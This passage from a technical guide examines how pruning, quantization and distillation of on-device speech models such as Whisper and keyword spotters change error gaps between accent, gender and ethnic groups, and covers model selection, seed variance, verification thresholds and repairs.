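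In whisper-large-v3, HQQ changed the WER significantly for only one accent in Common Voice, raising it by 0.73 points for speakers from England. Larger networks probably have more redundancy, so they can tolerate more rounding.

NF4 affected the groups differently from HQQ. In whisper-tiny, it significantly raised the WER for five of the seven accents and lowered the ratio between the worst- and best-served accents by 12%. As in the whisper-base example in the section on measuring gaps, the ratio fell because errors grew by a larger proportion for the best-served accent than for the worst-served one, so the lower ratio doesn't show that NF4 improved accuracy for the worst-served accent.

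NF4 did not consistently change WER less than HQQ either. In whisper-large-v3, NF4 significantly changed WER for 3 of 63 African accents, while HQQ did so for none. A difference this small could be due to chance, but it is a reason to test both methods on the model that will ship.

For a small model, the space saved by going from 8 bits to 4 may not be worth the risk. Whisper-tiny has 39 million weights, so it takes up about 39 megabytes at 8 bits per weight and roughly 22 at 4 bits, including the stored step sizes. A phone can usually spare the extra 17 megabytes.

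### Runaway output by accent

Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase over and over or produces a transcript far longer than the speech. Ginjala and colleagues counted a transcript as a loop if it contained more than five repetitions of five-word sequences or was more than three times as long as the correct text. In whisper-tiny, 4-bit HQQ raised the share of loops on AfriSpeech-200 from 1.5% to 5.8%. The increase was significant for 7 of 62 accents, including these three:

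| Accent | Clips | Loops at 16 bits | Loops at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanuri | 66 | 3 (4.55%) | 20 (30.30%) |
| Hausa | 196 | 3 (1.53%) | 18 (9.18%) |
| Yoruba | 648 | 8 (1.23%) | 41 (6.33%) |

These increases remained significant when the researchers made the definition of a loop stricter or looser. But the 66 Kanuri clips probably come from only about eight people. If one or two of their voices caused most of the loops, the rate among other Kanuri speakers could be much lower. The evidence for Yoruba is stronger because there are about ten times as many Yoruba clips.

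On Fair-Speech, loops for Black speakers rose from 0.51% to 1.28% of 7,807 recordings (from about 40 to 100). Increases for other groups were smaller and not significant. Model size and quantization method also mattered here. Loops in whisper-tiny increased significantly with NF4 for only one of the 62 African accents, and HQQ caused no significant increase for any accent in whisper-large-v3.

Average WER can hide these failures. Ginjala and colleagues removed loops before calculating each group's WER, so the 13.19-point rise for African accents doesn't include them. Even when loops are included, a few disastrous transcripts can produce the same average as many small mistakes. Suppose two groups each record 100 commands of ten words. In one group, every transcript has two wrong words. In the other, 98 transcripts are perfect and two contain 100 invented words each. Both groups have a WER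 of 20%, but the developer needs to fix a different problem in each.

A useful test report therefore gives each group's share of loops, and its WER with and without them. Software can detect repeated phrases without a correct transcript, so developers can also look for loops in the model's transcripts of unlabelled recordings. They should run the same check on the original model, since Ginjala and colleagues found that even uncompressed Whisper-large-v3 inserts many extra words when transcribing Indian-accented speech.

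Loops also became more common when Whisper kept five candidate transcripts at each step instead of only the most likely one. This happened in all eight combinations of model, precision and test set that the researchers tried, including those without quantization.

### How distillation works

In ordinary training, a network learns from the correct answer alone. In distillation, the student also learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible answer. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, give the student's loss as a weighted sum:

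student's loss = (1 − α) × loss against the correct answer + α × loss against the teacher's probabilities

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A second setting, the temperature T, controls how evenly the teacher spreads its probabilities. If z(i) is the teacher's raw score for answer i, then:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), summed over all answers j

Suppose the teacher scores a recording 4 for "stop", 2 for "start" and 0 for "go". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. At a temperature of 4, they are 51%, 31% and 19%. The higher temperature gives the student more information about which words the teacher scores as similar.

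The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher assigns a high probability to "start" when people with a certain accent say "stop", training the student to match the teacher's probabilities pushes it towards the same error.

### Distilled Whisper models

Ginjala and colleagues compared three Distil-Whisper students with larger Whisper models at several levels of precision. Across 27 comparisons on the three test sets, the ratio between the worst- and best-served groups was lower for the student in 21, higher in 4 and nearly the same in 2. All four increases were for distil-medium.en across ethnic groups on Fair-Speech, and they ranged from 1% to 15%.

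The students also had a higher average error rate than the teacher in all 27 comparisons. The increase ranged from 0.07% to 31% of the teacher's rate, and Ginjala and colleagues report that errors increased for every group. A lower ratio is a weak improvement here, because every group gets worse transcripts and the gap in percentage points can still grow.

The result still matters when a device can't run the teacher, because the alternative to the student is then another small model. Distil-large-v3 has about as many parameters as whisper-medium, so whisper-medium is a more useful comparison than the teacher. If the student makes fewer errors for the worst-served group than other models that fit on the device, choosing it helps that group, even though the teacher would have been better.

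Ginjala and colleagues do not know why the ratio usually fell, but they suggest that training on the teacher's transcripts may smooth out some patterns specific to the majority group. Another possible reason is that Distil-Whisper students keep the teacher's whole encoder and shorten only the decoder. When Kolluri and colleagues removed encoder layers instead, the gap between ethnic groups widened.

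In the exceptions, part of the difference may simply come from specializing in English. Distil-medium.en and the smallest student, distil-small.en, handle only English, while the models that the researchers compared them with appear to be multilingual.

### When distillation made results worse for some groups

Lukasik and colleagues trained the same network on ImageNet with and without distillation. Distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered accuracy on the ten hardest classes by 2.6 points. On a dataset where some classes had very few images, distillation raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 45.4% but lowered accuracy on the ten hardest classes from 2.3% to 0.9%.

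The same happened with groups of people when the task was to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Distillation raised average accuracy by 3.1 points, but lowered accuracy by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women. This experiment used random forests, which combine many decision trees, so it is only indirect evidence about neural networks for speech.

Rarity alone did not explain which classes lost accuracy. In another unbalanced image collection with only ten classes, distillation improved the hardest class by 4.4 points. Losses tended to occur where the teacher was confidently wrong, and the student often did even worse than the teacher there. In a controlled experiment with photographs of faces, *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) started with a student that classified gender about equally well across races, then had it imitate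 a teacher that was more accurate on average but worse for one race. The student's average accuracy improved, but it improved less for that race than for the others.

In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) found more encouragingly that, on data that included celebrity photographs, distilled students' predictions were fairer across demographic groups than those of the same networks trained without a teacher. Raising the distillation temperature usually increased this benefit, and at high temperatures some students were fairer than their teachers. The trend did not hold at extreme temperatures of 20 to 40.

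These findings are compatible if the effect depends on the teacher's errors. When the teacher gives a high probability to a wrong answer, a higher temperature lowers that probability, so the error has less influence on the student. Before distilling a keyword spotter, a developer can measure how often the teacher gives a high probability to a wrong word for each group. A group with many such errors is at particular risk from distillation.

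Average accuracy also shows little about which classes change. In one of Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's ImageNet experiments, distillation at T = 5 raised the student's average accuracy from 68.6% to 69.9%. Accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average in 190 of the 1,000 classes, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

For speech networks that learn from unlabelled recordings, the available evidence is about how strongly the networks associate speakers' gender or age with positive or negative speech, not about recognition errors. *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* distilled three such networks into students with two, four or six layers. The association with gender generally became stronger, while the association with age usually weakened. The number of layers made little difference.

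The two-layer students' error rates in recognizing speech sounds also rose, from 5–8% to 19–27%. The researchers did not break these errors down by group.

### Stereotypes in compressed language models

Lin and colleagues distinguish allocative harms, such as worse speech recognition for one group, from representational harms, such as stereotypes. Most research on bias in compressed language models measures stereotypes rather than how well the models work for different users.

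*Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias* (2023) found that quantization and distillation could reduce stereotype scores. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) give a reason to interpret such reductions cautiously. They tested four models with 8 or 14 billion parameters at 3 to 8 bits, using GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant. SmoothQuant quantizes the signals passing through the network as well as its weights, as many microcontrollers require.

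After Llama-3.1-8B was quantized to 3 bits, it assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite in 67% of cases, down from 73%, where 50% would mean no preference. Marcuzzi and colleagues explain that quantization made both kinds of sentence less likely, so the model became less certain without becoming less biased. The same compression raised its stereotype score from 3.8 to 13.0 on questions that lacked enough information to answer, and cut its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 63% to 43%. The stereotype score of another model, Qwen2.5-14B, did not rise at 3 bits.

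One of their tests does compare accuracy between genders, by having the model work out whom a pronoun refers to. Quantization usually changed the difference in accuracy between male and female pronouns by less than 3 points. The test compares the people described in the sentences, though, not the people using the model.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) show in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* that an overall stereotype score can hide opposite changes for different groups. When they compressed Llama-3.1-8B to 3 bits with OmniQuant, the overall score barely changed, but the model's preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 6 points for men and fell by about 4 points for women.

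Wu and colleagues also tested models' factual recall after pruning and quantization. The compressed models usually kept a larger share of their correct answers about obscure subjects than about famous ones, although they were still more accurate on the famous ones. This suggests that compression doesn't always remove rare knowledge first. But the result may not extend from rare facts to rare accents, or to distillation, which the researchers didn't test.

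### Comparing the three methods

The speech experiments used different models and amounts of compression, so they can't be used to rank the methods in general. The table gives gaps in percentage points where possible. The evidence comes from Ginjala and colleagues, except for the keyword-spotting and layer-removal results.

| Method tested | Model size | Change between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning keyword spotters, with retraining | Small convolutional networks | Little typical change up to 50% sparsity; relative gender gap usually wider above that |
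| Pruning half of Whisper's weights, no retraining | 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters | Accent gap wider at all five sizes; ethnicity gap wider at the four largest |
| Removing Whisper encoder layers | 24- and 32-layer encoders | Ethnicity gap wider after heavy pruning |
| 8-bit quantization | 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters | Few significant changes, most of them in small accent groups |
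| 4-bit quantization with HQQ | 39 million parameters | Accent gap wider; more loops for several African accents |
| 4-bit quantization with HQQ | 1.55 billion parameters | Few significant changes |
| Distillation | Three students, about 0.17 to 0.76 billion parameters | Ratio lower in 21 of 27 comparisons, with more errors for every group |

For Whisper-large-v3, 4-bit quantization was clearly better than pruning half the weights without retraining. Quantization reduces storage by roughly 70%, while pruning saves no storage unless the model is stored in a special file format. Quantization also avoided the large increase in errors for Black speakers that pruning caused.

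Ginjala and colleagues suggest that quantization is gentler than pruning because it does not selectively remove weights needed for rarer kinds of speech. Quantization still rounds some small weights to zero, but far fewer than pruning does. If NF4 uses its 16 levels about equally often, roughly one weight in 16 becomes zero, compared with one in two when pruning to 50% sparsity.

The choice between 8-bit quantization and distillation depends on whether storage or speed is the main limit. Whisper-large-v3 at 8 bits and distil-large-v3 at 16 bits both take up about 1.5 gigabytes. The quantized model is probably more accurate for each group, but the distilled model needs less computation because its decoder has fewer layers.

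Developers should also compare models of different sizes that need similar storage after compression. Whisper-medium at 4 bits needs about 0.43 gigabytes, slightly less than whisper-small at 16 bits. Before compression, the worst-group error rate on Fair-Speech was 12.4% for whisper-medium and 18.6% for whisper-small. Quantization would have to add more than 6 points to whisper-medium's rate before whisper-small had the lower one.

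## Selecting a model and its decision threshold

By this stage, the developer usually has several models that fit the device, with different features, architectures, compression methods or random seeds, and has to pick one. A wake-word or speaker-verification model also needs a threshold for its scores. Both decisions can change the accuracy gap between groups without changing any model's weights.

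### Why equally accurate models have different gaps

Models with the same average accuracy can have very different accuracy gaps between groups because, as with pruning, a small gain for a large group can offset a large loss for a small one. Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*. With ten equally common classes, an average accuracy of 94% could mean 94% on every class, or 100% on nine classes and 40% on the tenth.

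*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) defines its title term as the existence of several models that are equally accurate at a task but differ in their predictions or inner workings. The paper counts models as equally accurate if the difference is too small to matter in practice, as between 97.8989% and 97.8990%. Almost any development decision can produce such models, including the choice of features, training examples, model type and random starting weights. A developer who selects by accuracy alone therefore gets one of these models, with whatever accuracy gap between groups it happens to have.

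Black and colleagues argue that multiplicity can increase with accuracy, because a complex model draws a more intricate boundary between classes, and small changes in training can shift that boundary in more places. According to *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), later research found that adding requirements when selecting a model does not eliminate multiplicity in large networks, and that some multiplicity is inevitable with finite data.

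Multiplicity may also help a developer reduce a gap without losing accuracy. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model will often exist, unless the company has happened to find the fairest one. It adds that equally accurate models are easy to find, but that finding a specific one is difficult. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) offers methods for sampling equally accurate models and identifying the fairest.

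Selection is still limited to the models the developer can train. On the German and French datasets, the keyword spotters consistently performed better for men, so selection could shrink the gender gap but not reverse it. The developer also has to distinguish a fairer model from one that only looks fairer by chance on the test data.

### How much the random seed matters

Forde and colleagues trained a chest X-ray model 50 times, changing only the order of the training images. They scored how well each model separated patients with a condition from those without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For any one condition, the 50 scores differed by at most 0.023. But the difference between men and women in the share of real cases detected varied far more, by 22.6 percentage points for one condition.

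That range does not show that some of the models were generally much worse for one sex, because a couple of dozen borderline images could produce all of it. Some of the conditions studied had little more than 50 test examples per sex. Suppose that 12 of 50 real cases for each sex are borderline, and that each has an even chance of being detected whenever a model is retrained. The detection rate for each sex would then have a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between the two rates would have a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The highest and lowest of 50 such differences would typically be 22 points apart. The researchers also set a separate cutoff for each model, which adds further variation.

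In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) used a larger test set to look for the source of this variation. They trained a small network to predict from US census data whether people had high incomes. They measured the gap by averaging the differences between men and women in true-positive and false-positive rates. This gap varied widely across 50 runs, while the overall score barely changed.

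The order of the training data caused most of the variation. Gaps rose and fell together during training in runs with the same order but different starting weights, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 in runs with the same starting weights but different orders. High-earning women were the rarest group in the data, and the share of them whose predictions changed during training was almost twice that of any other group.

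Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested whether a random seed that gives high accuracy on one test set also does so on new data. He trained 60,000 networks on the same small photographs with different seeds, and split the test photographs in half. The quarter of networks that were most accurate on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the second. Nearly all the differences in accuracy between seeds came from the particular photographs in the test set.

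This result concerns average accuracy, and gaps between groups may behave differently. Ganesh and colleagues identified epochs that had given especially small or large gaps on validation data, took the last batches of training data from those epochs, and used them to continue training other networks. Those networks' gaps on separate test data also became small or large. The most recent training batches can therefore change the accuracy gap between groups in a way that carries over to new people.

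Jordan's result also has exceptions. Models trained with different seeds differed in real quality when training was short or unstable, or when the test data differed from the training data. The last condition may well apply to an on-device speech model, because users' microphones and rooms differ from those in the training recordings. A developer shouldn't assume that differences between seeds are all real or all noise.

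Training with many seeds takes a lot of compute, but Ganesh and colleagues found that a single run could substitute for many. They saved the network after each pass through the data, from pass 100 to pass 300, and the gaps in these saved versions were distributed like the gaps at the end of 200 separate runs. The method requires a long stretch of training after accuracy has levelled off, so it wouldn't suit the keyword spotters of Hutiri and colleagues, which were trained for only ten passes.

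### Three selection criteria for keyword spotters

To choose among their 864 candidates for each dataset, architecture and sample rate, Hutiri and colleagues compared three criteria:

1. **Highest accuracy.** Choose the model with the highest MCC.
2. **Lowest bias.** Choose the model with the lowest reliability bias.
3. **Lowest bias within a tolerance.** Discard every model with an MCC below 98.5% of the best one, then choose the model with the lowest reliability bias.

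The results for Google Speech Commands were:

| | Standard, 16 kHz | Standard, 8 kHz | Low-latency, 16 kHz | Low-latency, 8 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy: MCC | 0.877 | 0.868 | 0.804 | 0.778 |
| Highest accuracy: bias | 0.012 | 0.0098 | 0.00066 | 0.041 |
| Lowest bias: MCC | 0.849 | 0.815 | 0.762 | 0.740 |
| Lowest bias: bias | 0.00018 | 0.00019 | 0.00012 | 0.00016 |
| Within tolerance: MCC | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.804 | 0.775 |
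| Within tolerance: bias | 0.00077 | 0.0059 | 0.00066 | 0.0018 |

Selecting models only for low bias lowered the MCC by between 3.2% and 6.1%. Forde and colleagues discuss a survey that shows why this is a poor trade-off. Participants compared three imaginary skin-cancer detectors. The first was 89% accurate for women and 99% for men, the second was 90% and 92% accurate, and the third was 86% accurate for both. The third has no gap but is the least accurate for both groups. Most participants picked the first as the fairest, apparently because it had the highest average accuracy. A developer who wanted the best result for the worst-served group would pick the second.

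The tolerance rule seems to work much better. For the standard architecture at 16 kHz, the most accurate model has an MCC of 0.877, so the minimum acceptable MCC is 0.985 × 0.877 = 0.864. The rule selects a model with an MCC of 0.872 and about one-sixteenth of the most accurate model's reliability bias. Hutiri and colleagues recommend this rule, with a tolerance that suits the application.

Even if the change is real, it hardly helps the worst-served group. Treating the overall MCC as roughly the weighted average of the two genders' scores gives an estimate of each. If the most accurate model favoured men, it scored about 0.870 for women and 0.880 for men. The selected model scored about 0.872 for both, so the gap closed mostly because the score for men fell. If the most accurate model favoured women, both scores fell.

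### Is the 16-fold reduction real?

The following estimate is a rough approximation that Hutiri and colleagues did not publish. The test set has about 1,500 female and 3,700 male recordings. With 35 keywords, an MCC of 0.877 corresponds to an accuracy of about 88%. If each recording is independent:

standard error of the accuracy gap = √(0.88 × 0.12 / 1,500 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 3,700) ≈ 0.010

This is about 0.012 in reliability bias, the same as the starting value. On this test set, a model with no real gap would show an average bias of about 0.009 and would exceed 0.012 about 30% of the time, so the starting gap is hard to distinguish from zero. Repeated recordings by the same speakers make the true uncertainty even larger.

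The final reliability bias of 0.00077 is even less meaningful because it amounts to a difference of one recording. One extra correct answer on a female recording changes the score by about 0.0008, so the whole reduction from 0.012 corresponds to about 15 female recordings.

Searching through many candidate models makes such low values likely. If 20 models had no real gap and independent measurement errors of this size, the lowest measured bias among them would average about 0.0007. The errors are actually correlated, because all the models are tested on the same recordings, but the lowest of many noisy measurements will still usually understate that model's bias.

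The low-latency model at 8 kHz has a clearer gap, with a bias of 0.041 that is about 2.5 times the standard error of about 0.017 given by the same calculation. Replacing this model would raise the worst-served gender's MCC by roughly 0.02 if the original favoured men, or 0.006 if it favoured women. The replacement's measured bias of 0.0018 is still not good evidence that its true bias is that small, since a model with a true bias of 0.02 could easily get the same score by chance.

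Hutiri and colleagues say they calculated both accuracy and bias on the held-out test set, and they mention no other data for selecting models, so they appear to have chosen and scored the models on the same recordings. The tolerance rule may still be sound, but we can't tell from these results how much it reduces the gap for new speakers.

### Choosing on one set of speakers and reporting on another

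The remedy is to choose the model on validation data and measure its accuracy gap on recordings that played no part in the choice. The Google Speech Commands validation set has about 3,300 female and 7,100 male recordings, twice as many as the test set, so selecting on it would have been less noisy and would have kept the test set for an unbiased estimate of the gap. New data also matters because every method that Hashemizadeh and colleagues tested for reducing pruning's unequal effects, including their own, had trouble doing so on data the network had not trained on.

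How much of a model's apparent advantage lasts depends on how much the candidates really differ:

expected share that lasts = variance of real gaps / (variance of real gaps + variance of measurement noise)

If the candidates' real gaps have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, real differences account for 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance in measured gaps. If a model's measured gap is 3 points smaller than average, its expected gap on new speakers is then only 0.6 points smaller than average.

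A developer can estimate this share by applying Jordan's test to the gaps. They split the validation speakers into two halves, calculate every candidate's signed gap (for example, women's error minus men's) on each half, and check whether the two sets of gaps are correlated. A correlation near zero means choosing the candidate with the smallest gap is little better than choosing at random. A correlation of 0.6 means about 60% of the advantage seen on one half should appear on the other.

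The full procedure is:

1. **Separate the speakers.** Put each person in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and leave the test set alone until the end.
2. **Repeat the training.** Train each promising setting from at least five seeds. Otherwise, the developer may credit a feature or architecture with what one seed did.
3. **Choose a setting.** Discard settings with unacceptable average accuracy, then compare the others by worst-group error, averaged over seeds. If several are too close to separate, pick the cheapest to run.
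4. **Choose the model to ship.** Pick one of that setting's trained models, again using only the validation speakers.
5. **Report the result once.** Measure every group's error on the test speakers, with a confidence interval.

If the result is disappointing, the developer can choose another model, but should then recruit new test speakers. Otherwise the test set gradually becomes a second validation set. Separate test speakers are even more important when software searches compression settings automatically, since it can produce thousands of candidates.

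Developers can also use the models they don't ship to find unreliable predictions. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) uses how much models agree to decide when a prediction is reliable enough to use. Few devices could run ten wake-word models at once, but a developer can run them on a server before release and list the speakers for whom detection depends on the random training seed. If many of these speakers have the same accent, the training data probably contain too little of it.

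### Guarding against a flattering result

Even with separate test data, a developer can calculate the gap in several ways and report the smallest. A multiverse analysis shows these options by calculating the result for every reasonable combination of decisions. Psychologists developed the method to check whether a finding depended on how researchers had processed their data. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) adapted it to machine learning.

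One study used census data to predict which low-income Americans had public health insurance. It tested 61,440 combinations of nine design decisions, including the type of model, the decision threshold and how to group ages. It measured unfairness as the largest difference between racial groups in true-positive or false-positive rates. Across the combinations, this difference ranged from 0 (equal rates) to 1, the maximum possible, and its correlation with the model's overall accuracy was only 0.19.

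They then left each model unchanged and evaluated it in 28 ways. The evaluations differed in whether they merged minority groups, whether they left out certain groups, and which people the test data covered. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest unfairness scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model scored 1.0, the worst possible value, under the standard evaluation and 0, the best, under another.

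Much of this spread may come from very small groups. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the data, so its true-positive rate in the test set could depend on a few people and easily be 0% or 100%. Merging or excluding such groups removes these extreme values. The 94.5% figure therefore shows how much a small group can affect any measure based on the best and worst results, but it is not a good guide to how far someone could manipulate a comparison between two large groups.

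For a speech model, the decisions could include:

- whether to pool words or average over speakers
- whether to include repetitive loops
- whether to exclude noisy recordings
- whether to compare individual accents, regions or only native and non-native speakers

These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 versions of the gap, which a developer can calculate from existing transcripts without running the model again. The developer should name one version as the main result before seeing any of them, then report the range of the other 23. If pruning widens the gap in 22 of the 24 versions, the conclusion that it widens the gap is fairly safe, but if it does so in only 13, the result depends on how the developer measured the gap.

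Testing design decisions takes more computation because each combination requires a new model, but testing a sample of combinations may be enough. Simson and colleagues estimated each decision's importance from a random 1% of their results, about 600 models, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set. The sample reliably identified the few most important decisions but ranked the minor ones poorly.

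### Does the choice survive compression?

A developer may want to choose a model first and compress only that one. Ginjala and colleagues tested whether this is safe by ranking Whisper models by group ratio before and after compression. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the ranking did not change. Their table covers 11 combinations of test set and compression method, and tau was 1 in ten of them. (Their text gives the count as 11 out of 12.) In the other combination, 4-bit HQQ on Fair-Speech, two neighbouring models swapped places. Eight models form 28 pairs, so one swap gives a tau of (27 − 1) / 28 = 0.929.

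One of the perfect scores is hard to reconcile with other results. Pruning raised the ratio for Whisper-large-v3 on Fair-Speech by 58%, from about 3.0 to 4.7, and lowered the ratio for Whisper-small by 2%. In the same team's comparison of nine speech recognizers, uncompressed Whisper-small had a ratio of about 4.0. If that figure also holds in the pruning study, pruning should have reversed the ranking of the two models. The two studies may have handled repetitive loops differently, which could explain some of the mismatch.

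A stable ranking is also easier to get with these models than with a typical shortlist, because the largest has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. Smaller changes can reorder candidates of similar size and accuracy. A ranking also doesn't show how large the gaps are. Whisper-large-v3 kept its place after pruning, but its gap between Black and Asian speakers more than doubled.

The keyword-spotting study gives more direct evidence on similar candidates. Hutiri and colleagues chose up to three models by each of their criteria and then pruned them. Reliability bias rose most in the models chosen for low bias alone. They point out that reliability bias can't fall below zero, so a model that starts near zero has little room to change except by getting worse. Selection noise would have the same effect, because if a model's low score was partly luck, pruning would change some of its mistakes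 and tend to raise the score.

Models chosen by the tolerance rule still had lower bias after pruning than models chosen for accuracy. However, the researchers probably used the same test recordings before and after pruning, so part of the remaining advantage may be due to chance.

The researchers applied the criteria again to the pruned models. On Google Speech Commands, selecting by the tolerance rule gave an average bias 3.5 to 6.4 times lower than selecting for accuracy, a somewhat smaller reduction than the "order of magnitude" they describe. These figures also need to be confirmed on new speakers.

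It is therefore safer to compress several candidates and choose between them afterwards. Hutiri and colleagues suggest three candidates chosen for accuracy and three chosen by the tolerance rule. To save time, developers can usually skip compressing models that are already clearly worse for some group.

### How one cutoff can treat groups differently

Suppose that a speaker-verification model gives higher scores to voices more like the owner's, and that scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Then:

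false-reject rate = Φ((cutoff − average genuine score) / 10)

false-accept rate = 1 − Φ((cutoff − average impostor score) / 10)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With a shared cutoff of 58, three groups might have these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average genuine score | 70 | 76 | 66 |
| Average impostor score | 40 | 46 | 46 |
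| False rejects at 58 | 11.5% | 3.6% | 21.2% |
| False accepts at 58 | 3.6% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Cutoff that makes the two rates equal | 55 | 61 | 56 |
| Each error rate at that cutoff | 6.7% | 6.7% | 15.9% |

The model separates owners from impostors equally well in groups A and B, since their average scores are 30 points apart in both. But B's scores are all 6 points higher than A's, so the shared cutoff is too strict for A and too lenient for B. In group C, the averages are only 20 points apart, so no cutoff can bring both of C's error rates down to the level of the other groups.

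False rejects and false accepts harm people in different ways. Hutiri and Ding list frustration, exclusion and loss of access among the effects of false rejects, along with injury or death if someone can't call for help. False accepts can expose private information, drain the battery and increase data charges. A threshold that suits a banking service may therefore be much too strict for an emergency alarm.

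### Resetting the cutoff after compression

Compression can shift a model's scores without making the model worse at separating people. Suppose pruning lowers every score in the example by 3 points and the developer keeps the cutoff at 58. False rejects rise from 11.5% to 18.4% in group A and from 3.6% to 6.7% in group B. The shift is the same for both groups, but the gap between them grows from 7.9 to 11.7 percentage points because more of A's genuine scores were just above the cutoff.

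Lowering the cutoff to 55 restores all the original error rates. A developer who didn't lower it would wrongly conclude that pruning had damaged the model's ability to recognize group A. If pruning had instead moved A's genuine and impostor scores closer together, a new cutoff could only have reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

The developer should therefore choose a new cutoff for every compressed version, using validation speakers, and compare versions at the same overall false-accept rate. For a wake word, the developer could set that rate at one false alarm a week and then report missed activations for each group. Testing the compressed model at the old cutoff is also useful, because it shows how the model will behave if someone updates it but forgets to update the cutoff.

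### Should each group have its own cutoff?

In the example, separate thresholds would give groups A and B error rates of 6.7% for both kinds of error, without any retraining. Separate thresholds also helped on VoxCeleb, though probably by less than the measured amount. The device has to store only one extra number to use a separate threshold.

But to choose a cutoff, the device needs the speaker's group. A phone could ask its owner at enrollment, though many people would reasonably object to stating their nationality or gender to unlock it. Guessing from the voice would fail most often for people whose voices are unusual for their group. The problem is harder for a smart speaker that listens for a wake word, because there is no way to tell who will speak next. People also belong to several groups at once, so the cutoffs for a person's age, accent and gender may conflict.

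Cutoffs set for small groups are unreliable. If a group has 500 impostor trials and a false-accept rate of 1%, the estimated rate is based on about five false accepts and has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. Dividing speakers into smaller groups makes each group more uniform but leaves fewer trials for setting its cutoff.

Setting cutoffs by group also raises legal and privacy objections. Black and colleagues discuss the argument that choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models needs no special legal justification, because nobody is entitled to the other model. That argument is harder to apply to a cutoff that depends directly on a person's gender or ethnicity. Hutiri and Ding warn that a stored threshold contains personal information. In the example, anyone who found a cutoff of 61 on a phone could infer that its owner was in group B.

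They suggest studying a cutoff for each individual, which would avoid group labels and could adapt to someone whose voice is unusual for their group. Getting enough recordings is difficult, however. With five enrollment phrases and a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of a user's average score is 4.5 points. If that error raises a group A user's cutoff from 55 to 59.5, their false-reject rate increases from 6.7% to about 15%. Five phrases from one sitting also don't capture how the voice changes with a cold or in a noisy street. The device could start with the shared cutoff and adjust it gradually as it collects more scores, which it would store only locally.

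Hutiri and Ding also suggest setting a tolerance, as engineers do for physical parts, and requiring acceptable performance for every group instead of the best possible average. A developer can combine this with a shared cutoff, but false accepts may increase. In the example, keeping false rejects at or below 10% in all three groups means lowering the cutoff to about 53, which raises false accepts to about 9% in group A and 24% in groups B and C. If that is too insecure, the developer needs a model that separates group C's voices better.

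## Repairing a gap

If the chosen model is much less accurate for one group than another, the developer can try the repairs in the table, which are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

| Repair | What it takes | Use of group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pick another candidate | Models that already exist | Testing only |
| Compress less | More storage or computing power on the device | Testing only |
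| Change the compression method or calibration data | Another round of compression, sometimes with a few hundred recordings | Testing, and balancing the calibration data |
| Change the decoding | More computation for every request | Testing only |
| Fine-tune | Hours of recordings, usually with transcripts | Testing, and choosing recordings if the aim is to help one group |
| Compress with group information | Another round of compression and training | Testing and training |
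| Collect data and retrain | New speakers and a repeat of the whole workflow | Testing and recruitment |

Every repair needs test speakers labelled by group, because otherwise the developer can't tell whether it narrowed the gap. No repair requires the device to know its user's group.

Repairing one step can usually remove only the part of the gap that the step added. Pruning widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers in Whisper-large-v3 from 6.5 to 13.8 percentage points, so going back to the unpruned model would still leave a gap of 6.5 points.

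### Choosing or compressing differently

If the developer kept several compressed models, switching to another one requires only testing time, but the developer should still confirm the improvement on new speakers.

Compressing a model less can recover far more accuracy than fine-tuning it. When Kolluri and colleagues removed eight of the 32 encoder layers from their speech recognizer, its word error rate for Black speakers was 51.0%. Fine-tuning this smaller model lowered the rate to 49.3%, while removing only four layers instead gave a rate of 34.3%.

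A model may need more bits even if its average accuracy has not dropped. In *FairQuant*, Woergaard and Selvan (2026) trained DeiT-Tiny, a small image network, to diagnose skin lesions, then quantized it. Average accuracy was 81.3% at 32 bits and 81.4% at 4 bits. But accuracy for the worst-served of the three groups (female, male and unknown sex) fell from 81.0% to 79.1%, and the gap between groups grew from 0.8 to 5.7 points. At 8 bits, the worst-served group's accuracy was back at 81.0% and the gap was 0.7 points.

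If the device has no room for a larger model, a different compression method may help. *FairGRAPE* (Lin, Kim and Joo, 2022) compared ways of pruning a network that classifies gender from photographs of faces. Accuracy was lowest for Black people, at 90.5% before pruning. It fell to 78.9% with magnitude pruning, but only to 85.2% with SNIP. SNIP uses no group labels and removes the weights that matter least to the loss on one batch of examples.

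For methods such as Wanda, the developer can also redo the compression with calibration recordings balanced across groups. Ginjala and colleagues did not vary their calibration set, so their results can't show how much accuracy this would recover.

### Changing the decoding

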